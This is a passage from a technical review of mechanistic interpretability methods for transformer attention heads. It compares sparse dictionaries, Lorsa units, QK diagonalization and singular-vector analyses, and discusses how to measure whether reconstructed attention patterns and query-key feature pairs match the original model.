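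The weighting works only if value vectors are short at tokens from which the head moves no information. If all of a head's value vectors share a large constant component, their lengths are nearly equal and the attention sink keeps most of its weight. The weighting also reduces the penalty for errors on tokens with short value vectors, including errors about why the head attends to them.

### The bilinear dictionary

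In 2024, Wynroe and Sharkey trained the first sparse decomposition fitted to attention patterns instead of outputs. They trained two networks for each of layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small, counting from 0. Each network encodes the normalised residual stream in 2,400 sparse features. One network outputs the queries of all 12 heads, and the other outputs the keys.

The main term of the training loss is the KL divergence between the original attention pattern and the one computed from the reconstructed queries and keys. A second KL term combines the reconstructed keys with the original queries, and a third combines the original keys with the reconstructed queries. These two terms prevent the networks from rotating all queries and keys together, which would leave every attention score unchanged. A penalty on the feature activations, roughly the sum of their square roots, keeps the features sparse.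 The loss has no term for the reconstruction error of the queries or keys themselves.

About 14 to 20 features were active per token in each network. To check their choice of target, Wynroe and Sharkey also trained on squared error in the queries and keys. That version needed about 16,000 features to get patterns of similar quality, though they had not put much effort into tuning it.

So far this gives two lists of features and no account of which ones interact. Wynroe and Sharkey therefore wrote the score for head $h$ as a sum over query-key feature pairs,

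$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} f_m(x_i)\; M^h_{mn}\; g_n(x_j)$$

where $f_m$ and $g_n$ are the activations of query feature $m$ and key feature $n$, and $M^h_{mn}$ is the dot product of the directions that the two features write in that head. With 2,400 features on each side and 12 heads, $M$ has 69 million entries.

The largest entries need not be the most important. An entry's size doesn't reflect how active its features usually are, and some pairs of features never occur together in the right order, so their directions can overlap without harm. Wynroe and Sharkey instead trained a mask over the entries, again with KL from the original pattern as the loss, plus a penalty for each entry kept. The mask removed more than 99.9% of the entries and left 25,000 to 51,000, depending on the layer.

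Most of that reduction came from features that had stopped being active at all:

| Layer | Live query features | Live key features | Entries between live features, all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 | about 905,000 |
| 6 | 157 | 256 | about 482,000 |
| 10 | 270 | 466 | about 1,510,000 |

Dropping the dead features alone would remove about 98% to 99% of the 69 million. Among pairs of live features, Wynroe and Sharkey put the reduction at 80–90%, though their own counts suggest it was at least 89%. This is still a large simplification, and it fits their interpretation that a layer's attention depends on far fewer features than the residual stream contains. However, they acknowledge that poor training may have left many features dead that a better run would use.

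To test the reconstructed pattern, they substituted it for the original while the model ran, leaving the values unchanged, and measured the loss and the KL divergence of the predictions. This is a better test of routing than replacing the whole output, because any drop in performance must come from the pattern. The reconstruction recovered almost all of the performance lost by setting the pattern to zero.

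Zeroing the attention pattern, which amounts to zero ablation of the whole layer, is a weak baseline, as the paper acknowledges, because it raises the model's loss only slightly. A stricter baseline would be each head's average pattern at each position. A dictionary that only learned to leave attention on the first token might recover much of the loss relative to a zeroed pattern, but it would score poorly relative to the average pattern.

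The test also misses any misplaced attention between tokens with similar values. Wynroe and Sharkey relied on plots to compare the patterns themselves, including plots for two heads known to attend to names. They judged the match highly accurate, with minor discrepancies. A table of total variation by head, excluding the sink, would have made their result much easier to compare with later ones.

### QK diagonalization

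A year later, Jermyn and colleagues trained against squared error in the pattern and got less encouraging results. With rank-one features, which each contribute the product of one number from the reading token and one from the source token, they had trouble getting the normalised error down to about 0.25 while keeping L0 well below the head dimension. A head's score is already a sum of $d_{\text{head}}$ such products, one for each coordinate of the query and key, so a decomposition that needs as many terms is no simpler than the original.

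An error of 0.25 is also a lenient target. Suppose the original puts all its attention on one token. Moving 35% of it to a single other token gives a normalised squared error of 0.25, and so does spreading 50% of it thinly over many tokens. A head could therefore meet the target with a third to a half of its attention in the wrong place.

In almost every version Jermyn and colleagues tried, on the order of a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all the reduction in error. Many were quite specific, such as one for surnames and one for syllables in words that start with C or K. The remaining features barely affected the error, however many there were, although adding features usually lowers an autoencoder's error. When the researchers trained on one head at a time, these remaining features were mostly dead. When they trained on all heads of a layer together, half of the remaining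 features raised scores and half lowered them, with a net effect of about zero.

They suspect that rank-one features may be too limited, and they moved on to features with several dimensions. That would agree with He and colleagues' finding that Lorsa needs full-size queries and keys. The choice of distance may also have contributed. Squared error mostly reflects reading tokens with sharply focused attention, which induction produces, so features for more diffuse attention would have had little error to reduce.

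In Wynroe and Sharkey's design, any query feature can interact with any key feature, whereas a diagonal feature has exactly one partner. If a head attends from a month to several kinds of number, their bilinear dictionary can use one query feature with several key features, while a diagonal dictionary must repeat the query side for each. This flexibility may explain the better bilinear result, but the two projects used different models and reported different measures, so it is hard to say how much better that result was.

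### Results from 2025

Gibson reports one of the few pattern distances in plain units. For six heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, he approximated each key as the sum of a part that depends on position and a part that depends on the token. The approximation is not exact because the model's normalisation step mixes the two parts. Across 100 texts, the typical total variation between the approximate and true patterns was 0.05.

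The same distance of 0.05 is much stronger evidence of a close match here than in the sink example, because these heads spread their attention widely over the preceding text, so no single token can hide the disagreement. But these heads are also fairly easy to approximate. In the first layer, the residual stream contains only the token and its position, and Gibson picked heads whose scores depend only weakly on content. Such a head's average pattern might already be close to the true one on most texts. Gibson's approximation is also not a sparse dictionary, so 0.05 is only a useful reference point for judging one.

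The clearest conflict between output and attention pattern comes from a toy model. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied a predecessor of Bushnaq and colleagues' weight decomposition to a transformer with two attention layers of one head each. In every sequence, a special token occurs twice, the second time at the end, and the model must predict the token that followed its first occurrence. This requires the token after the first special token to attend back to it in layer 1, which marks that token so that the final token can attend to it in layer 2.

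| Measure, using only the important subcomponents | Value |
|---|---|
| KL between the predictions | 0.0001 |
| KL between the attention patterns, layer 1 | 0.385 |
| KL between the attention patterns, layer 2 | 0.002 |

The predictions are almost identical, and the layer 2 attention patterns are nearly as close. Average total variation is at most the square root of half the average KL divergence, or about 0.03 for layer 2. For layer 1 the limit is 0.44, so a large part of the attention there could be on the wrong positions.

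The disagreement is probably at tokens where attention doesn't matter. In layer 1, only the token after the first special one has to attend to a specific position, and the decomposition's single query subcomponent is active almost nowhere else. Without an active query, all scores are zero and the softmax spreads attention evenly, as Christensen and Smith point out in a caveat about their GPT-2 experiments. The original head presumably attends less evenly at those tokens, with no effect on the answer. At the one token where attention matters, the decomposition attends to the first special token with a weight of about 1.

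Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the decomposition is meant to describe. Christensen and Smith want the smallest set of parts that a given prediction needs, so it is correct for their purpose to leave out an idle head's attention. As a description of where layer 1 attends, however, the decomposition is wrong at most tokens. One could weight each reading token by how much its attention affects the final output, but the distance would then have the same weakness as the output measures, because attention among interchangeable tokens would not count. It seems safer to report both the plain distance and the distance at the tokens the circuit uses.

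### Units that match no original head

All these comparisons require pairing each reconstructed pattern with an original one. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition keeps the original heads, because every subcomponent has a slice for each head. One can therefore rebuild a head's pattern from a few chosen query-key pairs and compare it with the original. Bushnaq and colleagues do this for one pair whose query side is active almost everywhere and whose key side responds to punctuation, brackets and newlines. This pair accounts for much of most heads' attention to earlier full stops, commas and line breaks.

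Attention patterns rebuilt from separate pairs do not sum to the full pattern, because the softmax exponentiates the scores and so multiplies the pairs' effects. Suppose three tokens start with scores of 0, and two pairs each add 2 to the score of the first. Either pair alone gives that token a weight of 0.79, and both together give it 0.96. A pattern rebuilt from one pair is therefore evidence of which tokens the pair favours, but it does not measure the pair's share of the attention.

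Lorsa's units and SAE features cannot be paired this way, so researchers look at what each source token contributes. For an SAE feature, this is the source contribution $c_{ij}$ defined earlier, and Kissane and colleagues call this breakdown direct feature attribution. Summing the same terms by head instead of by source token shows how much each head contributed on a given prompt. Kissane and colleagues also estimate each head's share without a prompt, using the length of that head's slice of the feature direction. In a layer with two heads, slices of lengths 3 and 1 give shares of 75% and 25%.

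Direct feature attribution uses the original attention weights, so it cannot reveal a mistake in routing. The equivalent for a Lorsa unit, which He and colleagues call the unit's z pattern, can reveal such a mistake. It consists of the terms $\tilde a^m_{ij}\,(w^V_m\cdot x_j)$ that add up to the unit's activation. An SAE feature's contributions may combine the patterns of many heads, but a Lorsa unit's come from a single set of queries and keys. If the z pattern points to the wrong token, one can look for the cause in those queries and keys.

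For the prompt "36+62=" in Llama-3.1-8B, six units carry the two numbers to the last position, three for each number. The z patterns of the first three point to "36". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. The z patterns show which token each unit reads, but not whether the original heads read the number in the same three pieces, or even whether the same heads read it.

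### Tracing units back to heads

To connect Lorsa units with the original heads, He and colleagues use an oblique projection. At each token, they write a head's output as a combination of the units' outputs, which generally overlap in direction. Suppose two active units write (1, 0) and (1, 1), and a head writes (2, 1). The head's output is the sum of the two units' outputs, so both coefficients are 1. Projecting onto each unit separately would give 2 and 1.5, because it counts the overlap twice. Because the heads and the units add up to nearly the same layer output, a unit's coefficients over all heads sum to about one. The researchers also write each unit's output as a combination of the heads' outputs, and they average the coefficients in both directions over more than a million tokens.

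For each unit they then count the fewest heads that together account for over 90% of it:

| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa units in Pythia-160M |
|---|---|
| One | about a half |
| Two | about a quarter |
| Three | about an eighth |
| More than three | about an eighth |

So half the units come from more than one head. Elsewhere in the paper, He and colleagues give a figure of about a quarter, which matches this table only if it refers to just the units spread over exactly two heads, or just those spread over three or more.

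The counts depend on the averaging and the threshold. If a unit comes from one head in half its contexts and from another head in the rest, it counts as spread over two heads, although no single context involves both. A unit that is 85% one head and 15% another also counts as spread over two. The coefficients can also be unstable when several units write in nearly the same direction, because large positive and negative coefficients can then produce the same sum.

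When the projection traces a unit to one head, one can measure the distance between the unit's attention pattern and the head's at tokens where the unit is active. When a unit comes from several heads, it can reasonably be compared with an average of their patterns, weighted by each head's share. For example, a unit that continues repeated phrases with "you" comes almost equally from two induction heads in the same layer, so its pattern would be compared with the average of theirs.

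However, even a perfect assignment to one head matches the unit to the head only in what they write, because the projection uses outputs alone. A unit that copies the same name from the wrong mention still traces to the right head. If a head does two jobs at the same reading token, a unit that performs only one of them should not have the head's whole attention pattern, so some distance between the two patterns would be correct.

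### Adding up source contributions

Pairing becomes unnecessary if one compares everything the layer takes from each source token. The contribution of token $j$ to the output at token $i$ is, in the original and in Lorsa,

$$C_{ij} = \sum_h a^h_{ij}\,W^h_{OV}\,x_j, \qquad\quad \hat C_{ij} = \sum_{m\ \text{active}} \tilde a^m_{ij}\,(w^V_m\cdot x_j)\,w^O_m$$

Both are vectors of the same size, and each set adds up over $j$ to the layer's output or its prediction, apart from constant offsets. One can then measure the error source by source:

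$$E_i = \frac{\sum_j \lVert C_{ij}-\hat C_{ij}\rVert^2}{\sum_j \lVert C_{ij}\rVert^2}$$

In the three-token example, the contributions are 0.8, 0.1 and 0 in the original and 0.1, 0.8 and 0 in the replacement, so $E_i$ is about 1.5 even though the output error is zero. Attention sinks need little special treatment, because a token with a tiny value vector contributes almost nothing however much attention it gets.

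Part of this error comes from sparsity rather than routing, because Lorsa keeps only a few units active per token and $\hat C_{ij}$ omits what the others would have contributed. An SAE on the same layer gives a rough reference, since its error comes only from the dictionary. If Lorsa's per-source error is much larger than the SAE's while their output errors are close, misplaced attention is a likely reason.

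A simpler version keeps only the lengths $\lVert C_{ij}\rVert$, rescales them to sum to one and compares them by total variation. It is easier to plot, but it discards what the layer took from each token. Suppose the original layer takes a name from one token and a number from another, while the replacement takes the wrong kind of information from each. If the contributions are equally large in both layers, the lengths agree perfectly even though the vectors differ.

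Sums over heads or units also hide opposing contributions. Layer 10 of GPT-2 Small has one head that copies names and another that suppresses copying. When both read the same name and their effects cancel to zero, a replacement with neither behaviour matches their sum exactly. A decomposition can also add opposing units that the original does not need, as with Jermyn and colleagues' cancelling features.

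Errors in attention and values can also cancel out. Suppose the original gives a surname 0.8 of its attention. A replacement can give it 0.4, double its value, and put the other 0.4 on a token to which it assigns a value of zero. Every source contribution is then correct, but the attention pattern is wrong. Where the projection supplies a partner for a unit, comparing patterns would expose this, so checks of contributions and patterns work best together.

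Neither check can distinguish between two reasons for attending to the same token. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the earlier "Sally" is both a name and the token that followed the previous "Aunt". A unit that attends to names and a unit that continues repeated phrases could give that token the same score, and then their patterns, z patterns and contributions on this text would be identical. The units would differ only in which features of the two tokens produced the score.

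## Whether the query-key feature pairs are the right ones

Comparing the reasons behind two equal attention scores requires splitting each score into contributions from the features of the query and key tokens. The algebra is short and works for any dictionary of features, including a bad one.

### Expanding a score

An SAE on the residual stream splits the vector of token $i$ into a reconstruction, made of active features and the constant offset $b$, and a remainder $e_i$:

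$$x_i = \hat x_i + e_i, \qquad \hat x_i = \sum_m f_m(x_i)\, d_m + b$$

Kamath and colleagues substitute this for both tokens in the formula for the attention score. Multiplying out gives

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = \underbrace{\sum_{m,n} f_m(x_i)\, f_n(x_j)\; d_m^\top W_{QK}\, d_n}_{\text{feature pairs}} + \underbrace{\sum_m f_m(x_i)\, d_m^\top W_{QK}\, b + \sum_n f_n(x_j)\, b^\top W_{QK}\, d_n + b^\top W_{QK}\, b}_{\text{bias terms}} + \underbrace{e_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j + \hat x_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j}_{\text{error terms}}$$

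Each feature pair's term is the product of the two activations and a number that depends only on the weights. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write out the same expansion without the error terms. In models such as GPT-2, the queries and keys have their own constant offsets. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, absorb these by appending a 1 to every residual vector and an extra row and column to $W_{QK}$.

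The terms add up to the score for any dictionary, even one of random directions, because whatever the features miss goes into the error terms $e_i$ and $e_j$. Checking the sum therefore tests only the arithmetic. The share of the score left in the error terms and the number of feature pairs needed to account for the rest do vary with the quality of the dictionary, but neither is very informative until one removes the terms that have no effect on attention.

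### Terms that cancel in the softmax

Suppose a head gives three source tokens scores of 5, 3 and 3. One feature pair adds 3 at every source token, and another adds 2 at the first token only. Ranking the first token's terms by size puts the pair that adds 3 first, but that pair has no influence on where the head attends. Without it, the scores would be 2, 0 and 0, which produce exactly the same attention pattern (0.79, 0.11 and 0.11).

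Any term that combines a feature of the reading token with the source token's constant offset cancels in this way, at least in models that don't rotate queries and keys. A term that combines the reading token's offset with a feature of the source token doesn't cancel. Kamath and colleagues found such a term in the heads that pick the answer to multiple-choice questions. These heads generally attend more to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and the effect is stronger when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer.

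Cancellation also makes the sign of a score uninformative. Liu and Deng computed average scores between SAE features in several models. The averages were strongly positive in the middle layers of Gemma 2 and negative in almost every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. We can infer little about attention from this difference, because adding a large enough constant to all of Llama's scores would make the averages positive without changing any attention pattern.

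The remedy is to compare each term across source tokens. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* uses a quantity called relative attention, which subtracts the average score of the other tokens:

$$\tilde s_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{i-1}\sum_{l \le i,\; l \ne j} s_{il}$$

Relative attention is positive for any token that gets more than an even share of the attention. Because the formula is linear, we can apply it to each term separately. In the example, the first token's relative attention is 2. The pair that adds 3 everywhere contributes 0, and the other pair contributes the full 2.

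Comparing a token with the average of the others can still fail to answer the researcher's question. Suppose a head has ten source tokens with equal starting scores. One feature pair adds 9 to the two names, "Sally" and "Mary", and a second pair adds 1 to "Sally" alone. Relative to the average of the other nine tokens, the first pair contributes 8 to "Sally" and the second contributes 1. Relative to "Mary", they contribute 0 and 1. The first pair explains why the head attends to names, and the second explains why it prefers "Sally" to "Mary". To explain why a model chose B over A and C, a researcher has to compare B with A and C.

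Kamath and colleagues regard this competition between tokens as a limitation of their method. They have the terms for every source token, including negative ones, but no automatic way to find the negative terms that mattered.

### How much is left in the error terms, and how few pairs suffice

Comparing across source tokens can change the error share considerably. Here are made-up terms for two source tokens:

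| Terms | "Sally" | "visiting" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature pairs | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Reading token's features with source offset | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Reading token's offset with source features | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Offset with offset | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Error terms | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2 |
| Score | 9.5 | 2.5 | 7 |

The error terms make up 5% of the head's score for "Sally", but 29% of the difference between that score and its score for "visiting". Reporting the sizes of the separate error terms is also useful, because a large positive one and a large negative one can cancel out.

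An attention score multiplies two reconstructions, so their errors compound. If a dictionary captures 90% of what a head reads from each of the two tokens, the captured parts together account for only 81% of the score. The problem grows when errors build up over layers, which is why Kamath and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream. When they used transcoders for the attention layers, or SAEs on attention outputs, error terms dominated their graphs. Even with residual-stream SAEs, they could trace the "correct answer" feature in the multiple-choice prompt only part of the way, because error terms hid its inputs from other tokens.

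Counting the pairs that suffice is also difficult. If 50 features are active at each of the two tokens, there are 2,500 pairs, and the number that matter depends on how finely the dictionary divides directions into features. Liu and Deng point out that a larger dictionary may split one direction into several features, each with a fraction of the original's pair score. If the reading feature and the source feature each split into equal halves, one pair that contributed 4 becomes four pairs that contribute 1 each, so the explanation looks four times as long even though the head hasn't changed.

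The usual rule for counting can also make a score look simpler than it is. Franco and Crovella treat as noise the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, and count what remains. For terms of 4, 4, 4, −4 and −4, the count is one, although all five terms are equally large. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* reports a similar count together with a second measure that uses absolute values. For $n$ terms $t_1, \dots, t_n$ it is

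$$S = \frac{\big(\frac1n\sum_k |t_k|\big)^2}{\frac1n\sum_k t_k^2}$$

which runs from $1/n$, when only one term is nonzero, to 1, when all are equally large. For the five terms above it is 1, so the two measures disagree completely.

A stricter check keeps only the chosen pairs at all source tokens, recomputes the attention pattern and compares it with the original. Wynroe and Sharkey did this when they trained a mask over their bilinear dictionary. The check needs no special rule for the terms that cancel, but it still tests only whether the pairs are sufficient on the text used.

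### Transforming queries and keys together

A head's queries and keys are not unique. For any invertible matrix $M$ of size $d_{\text{head}} \times d_{\text{head}}$, one can replace every query $q$ by $M^\top q$ and every key $k$ by $M^{-1}k$, and each score stays the same:

$$(M^\top q)\cdot(M^{-1}k) = q^\top M M^{-1} k = q\cdot k$$

For example, doubling all queries and halving all keys leaves every attention pattern unchanged. A decomposition that differs from the head only in this way reproduces its scores exactly, but its squared error on the queries equals their squared length. An error measured on queries or keys alone can therefore be large even when the decomposition is correct. Cosine similarities between two features' keys are also unreliable, because $M$ can stretch some directions and not others.

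The number of terms in a score also depends on the coordinates. A query of (1, 1) and a key of (1, 1) have a dot product of 2, the sum of two terms of 1. If both are rotated by 45 degrees, they become about (1.41, 0), and their dot product is still 2 but has only one nonzero term. A score that splits into few terms is therefore evidence about the head only if the coordinates were chosen for some reason other than producing few terms.

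The product $W_{QK}$ does not change under these transformations, so it is safer to describe features as directions in the residual stream and to compare pairs through $W_{QK}$. A dictionary trained on queries and keys needs an extra constraint, such as the additional loss terms in Wynroe and Sharkey's design. Rotary position encoding removes most of the freedom in choosing $M$, because $M$ must then leave the scores unchanged at every distance between tokens. If the encoding rotates each pair of coordinates at a different speed, $M$ can only rotate and rescale within those pairs.

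### The right pattern for the wrong reason

Suppose a head gives names a score of 4 and all other tokens a score of 0. A decomposition of this head instead gives 4 to tokens that start with a capital letter and 0 to all others. In the test text, every name starts with a capital and nothing else does, so the scores are identical, and so are the patterns, the source contributions, the outputs and the loss.

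| Source token | Head's score | Decomposition's score |
|---|---|---|
| "Sally" | 4 | 4 |
| "feeling" | 0 | 0 |
| "sally" | 4 | 0 |
| "Whenever" | 0 | 4 |

When "sally" appears next to two tokens that score 0, the head gives it 0.965 of the attention, but the decomposition predicts one third. If this happens at one reading token in 10,000, it raises the average total variation by only 0.00006, so a larger sample of ordinary text would barely help. Separating the two explanations requires text chosen for that purpose. Both of the last two rows are necessary because a decomposition that responds to capitalised names fails only on "sally", and one that responds to any token with either property fails only on "Whenever".

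How the mistake appears depends on where the scores come from. Lorsa and QK diagonalization learn their own queries and keys, so they can produce the wrong score for "sally". An expansion through the model's own $W_{QK}$ always has the right total, but if its dictionary has a feature for capitalised names and none for other names, the score of 4 for "sally" ends up in the error terms. A sudden rise in the error share on text with uncapitalised names is a useful warning that the features are wrong.

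This confusion can arise often in real heads because several feature interactions commonly favour the same token. Kamath and colleagues studied a version of the "Aunt Sally" prompt in which the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text stops after the second "Aunt Mary". They found two separate interactions that led Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads to attend to "Sue". One matched "Mary" features at the reading token with "token after Mary" features at the source, and the other matched "name of an aunt or uncle" features at both tokens. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contributed little. A decomposition with only one of the two main interactions could reproduce attention to the right token here but fail on prompts where the other was needed.

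The same study has a less settled example. For the model to continue "Aunt" with "Sally", some earlier head must pass the first "Sally" token the information that "Aunt" came before it. Kamath and colleagues explain that head's scores mainly by "first name" features at "Sally" and "title before a name" features at "Aunt". But a title normally comes right before its name, so a head that attended to the previous token because of its position would also attend from "Sally" to "Aunt". They left position out of this analysis, noting that it probably matters when a text has several titles and names.

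### Tests with planted answers

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by building a task in which they know what the head has to match. Lee and colleagues trained a single head on a retrieval task with 16 source tokens. Each source token carries two hidden codes, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and one of ten labels. The reading token carries the same two codes as one of the source tokens, but in different directions of the 32-dimensional input than the source tokens use. To output the right label, the head has to find the source token whose codes match. It succeeded 99% of the time, except in one version with continuous codes and a head dimension of 8, where accuracy was about 85%.

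They then tried to recover the codes from the queries and keys. To isolate $z_1$, they compare a key whose $z_1$ matches the query's with a key whose $z_1$ doesn't, giving both keys the same $z_2$:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k_{\text{match}}^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k_{\text{mismatch}}^\top\big]$$

Suppose each code is a single number, 1 or −1, and that the query and key are just the pairs $(z_1, z_2)$. When $z_1$ matches, the average product of the first coordinates is 1, and when it doesn't, the average is −1. All other averages are zero because $z_2$ is random. $\Delta C$ therefore has a 2 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, which correctly identifies the first dimension as the only one where the head matches $z_1$. In general, the number of large singular values of $\Delta C$ estimates the dimension of the code, and the singular vectors show where it lies in the queries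 and in the keys.

Lee and colleagues varied the dimensions of the two codes from 2 to 6 for a head of dimension 8, and from 4 to 12 for a head of dimension 16. The method recovered both dimensions as long as their sum was below the head's. When the codes together needed more room than the head had, the head compressed them into overlapping directions, and the recovered dimensions were wrong. As a further check, they exchanged the recovered parts of two keys. Exchanging both codes moved all the attention from one token to the other, while exchanging random subspaces of the same size moved much less. (The random control gets weaker as the codes fill the head, because it then exchanges nearly the whole key.)

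This is good evidence that the method finds what a researcher is looking for, provided the comparison isolates it. If $z_2$ always equalled $z_1$ in the small example, as capitals coincide with names, all four entries of $\Delta C$ would be 2. The method would return a single direction mixing the two codes, and the researcher would label it as whichever code they had set out to find. Lee and colleagues also found that the heads often matched each coordinate of a code separately, so the planted code was not quite the unit that the heads used.

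The method was applied to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen3-4B Instruct, using prompts that put nine objects in nine boxes and ask where one of the objects is. A head can find the box from the object's order in the list or from its identity. Order information usually took two or three dimensions, and identity information took nine or ten. Each attention score was then split into an order part, an identity part and an unexplained remainder. In the example given, some of the score remained unexplained, and the order part favoured a wrong box, an error that is easy to miss in the final attention pattern.

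When the two subspaces overlap, the split depends on which one is removed first. For example, a query of (2, 2) and a key of (1, 1) have a dot product of 4. If the order information lies along (1, 0) and the identity information along (1, 1), removing the order part first assigns 2 to each, while removing the identity part first assigns all 4 to identity. Lee and colleagues remove order first because it has fewer dimensions, and this choice can only raise order's share.

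Christensen and Smith's toy induction model has a planted circuit rather than planted features. The circuit consists of the two attention steps needed to find the token that followed the special token's first occurrence. Their weight decomposition could use 100 subcomponents per matrix, but it kept only one for the queries and one for the keys in each layer, and these were active at the expected tokens.

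Christensen and Smith also tested what causes the attention in layer 1. The key subcomponent seems to match each token with the next position. When they removed the position from the reading token's query, its attention to the special token dropped from 1.0 to 0.09. Attention spread evenly over the available tokens would average about 0.06, so there is little sign that the head also recognises the special token by its identity.

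If the reason is purely positional, the original head may well attend to the previous token throughout the text. The decomposition's query subcomponent is active almost only after the special token, so it would capture the right cause but in too few places. This would also fit the poor agreement between the layer 1 patterns at other tokens.

Christensen and Smith's experiment on GPT-2 Small, which used only two sentences, shows how a decomposition can invent its parts. With so little text, a decomposition can produce the right output through a new mechanism built from weights that the original model doesn't use on these sentences. The subcomponents can still add up to the original weights, as required, because an invented part and its opposite cancel out. They reduce the problem by replacing a random selection of layers at a time, so that an invented mechanism cannot rely on the others being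 present. Christensen and Smith caution that ground truth is hard to establish even for small transformers, and that their own evidence comes largely from ablations.

### What singular vectors show

The weights of a head limit which pairs it can respond to, and singular value decomposition gives one way to read them. It writes $W_{QK}$ as

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

where the $u_k$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the $v_k$. Each term responds when the reading token has a component along $u_k$ and the source token has one along $v_k$. Unlike the coordinates of queries and keys, these directions don't depend on $M$.

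*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* reports a test in a toy model that learns 20 features in 10 dimensions. The model's attention head should attend when one chosen feature is present in the reading token and another in the source token. After training, $W_{QK}$ had one large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors pointed along the two chosen features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 chosen pairs, all the chosen features lined up with singular vectors.

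Singular vectors need not match features exactly, even when the head works perfectly. The paper proves that, for a single chosen pair, training turns each singular vector away from any features that overlap with the chosen one. Suppose the source tokens have two features, "name" along (1, 0) and "capital" along (0.6, 0.8). The singular vector for a head that attends to names is then (0.8, −0.6), which has a dot product of 0.8 with "name" and 0 with "capital". The head doesn't respond to capitals, even though the two features overlap. Comparing the singular vector with both features would show this, whereas its similarity to "name" alone might look disappointing. In the paper's toy model, the average similarity stayed above 0.75 when the features overlapped about as much as the SAE features measured in GPT-2.

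Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the evidence from real models is indirect. If singular vectors match the features a head uses, a few terms should account for most of a score. Franco and Crovella tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just as John hands something to the other person, so that the model should supply "Mary". They considered cases where a head put more than half its attention on one token, leaving out attention to the first token. By their counting rule, 20 or fewer of the 64 terms were usually enough, and often only two or three were needed. Counts were also low on unrelated text.

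The exceptions make sense. A head that attends to the previous token used mainly one term, while one that attends to earlier copies of the current token used many, presumably because it has to compare tokens along many directions.

The later paper repeated the analysis with relative attention. In Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough for heads involved in the same task. When the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random and kept the singular values, the sparsity disappeared, so a few large singular values cannot explain it. The largest contributions often came from terms with the smallest singular values, so ranking terms by their weights alone would have missed them.

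This supports the view that many heads respond to few directions at a time. It doesn't show what the directions mean, because a direction for names and one for capitals would give equally sparse results. A head also has at most $d_{\text{head}}$ singular vectors, so no more than that many pairs can each line up with a separate one. In the toy model, when the head had to recognise more pairs than that, the least important pairs shared singular vectors.

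Kamath and colleagues used the weights for a simpler check on heads involved in judging whether a statement is true. For "The color of a banana is yellow?", one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they don't. The pair of "yellow" and "banana" features raises the attention score in the first group and lowers it in the second. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ also tend to be positive in the first group and negative in the second. Computing them requires no dictionary, so they independently support the signs of the feature pairs, though not the particular features.

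### Scoring pairs without text

The factor $d_m^\top W_{QK}\,d_n$ in the expansion scores a pair of features and can be computed without any text. Liu and Deng computed it, up to scale, for all pairs of SAE features in Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B, using the weights of the next attention layer. They then applied a softmax as if every feature in the dictionary were a source token. They called a feature a query specialist if its ten highest-scoring partners received more than 95% of its attention in at least one head. On average, 54% of the features in Gemma-2-9B were query specialists, compared with 10% in Llama.

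The comparison between the models is weak because the Llama dictionary has 32,768 features and the Gemma dictionary has 16,384. Each Llama feature therefore competes with about twice as many others, and it may represent a smaller piece of a concept. A real head also distributes attention over the tokens in a text, never over all features at once.

Liu and Deng checked their results by removing features on the texts that activate them most. Depending on the layer and model, removing a query specialist typically disturbed the attention pattern 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a feature of similar length that had failed the test in every head. For features that attract attention as sources, the ratio was 9 to 37. This confirms that the selected features influence attention, but not that their listed partners are correct. A feature that makes a token attend to names would pass this check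 even if its listed partners were all about capital letters.

Bushnaq and colleagues score pairs of weight subcomponents, and they include the distance between the tokens. On a given text, query subcomponent $c$ and key subcomponent $c'$ contribute

$$(v_c\cdot x_i)\;\big(u_c^\top R_\tau\, u_{c'}\big)\;(v_{c'}\cdot x_j)$$

to the score in a head, where $u_c$ and $u_{c'}$ are the slices for that head and $R_\tau$ is the rotation for distance $\tau$. They call this the data-dependent interaction strength. Its sum over all pairs gives the score, again by construction, apart from scaling and the small remainder that the subcomponents leave out.

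The static interaction strength can be computed with almost no text. It replaces the two activations with the lengths of $v_c$ and $v_{c'}$, and uses text only to determine whether each subcomponent is usually positive or negative when it matters. Because every head has its own softmax, Bushnaq and colleagues subtract each head's mean and divide by its standard deviation before comparing heads. This puts the heads on one scale but doesn't remove terms that cancel between source tokens.

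A large interaction isn't always an important one. The query subcomponent for verbs like "is" is strongly active on most such verbs, but it usually matters for the model's output only after words like "it" or "there". In "the challenge is enormous", it is active but unnecessary, and a data-dependent strength would still count its contribution to the score. Estimates of which subcomponents are unnecessary are also imperfect. When the supposedly unimportant subcomponents were weakened in the most damaging combination found in 20 steps of search, the KL divergence of the model's predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps, it was 25.

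### Distance and normalisation

With rotary position encoding, a feature pair's score depends on the distance between the query and key tokens. Suppose a query and a key lie along the same direction in a plane that rotates by 30 degrees per token. Their dot product is proportional to 1 for a token attending to itself, 0.87 for the previous token, 0 at a distance of three and −1 at a distance of six. Real heads combine many planes that rotate at different speeds, but the same pair can still increase attention to nearby tokens and reduce it to more distant ones. Liu and Deng's pair score omits the rotation, so strictly it describes a token attending to itself.

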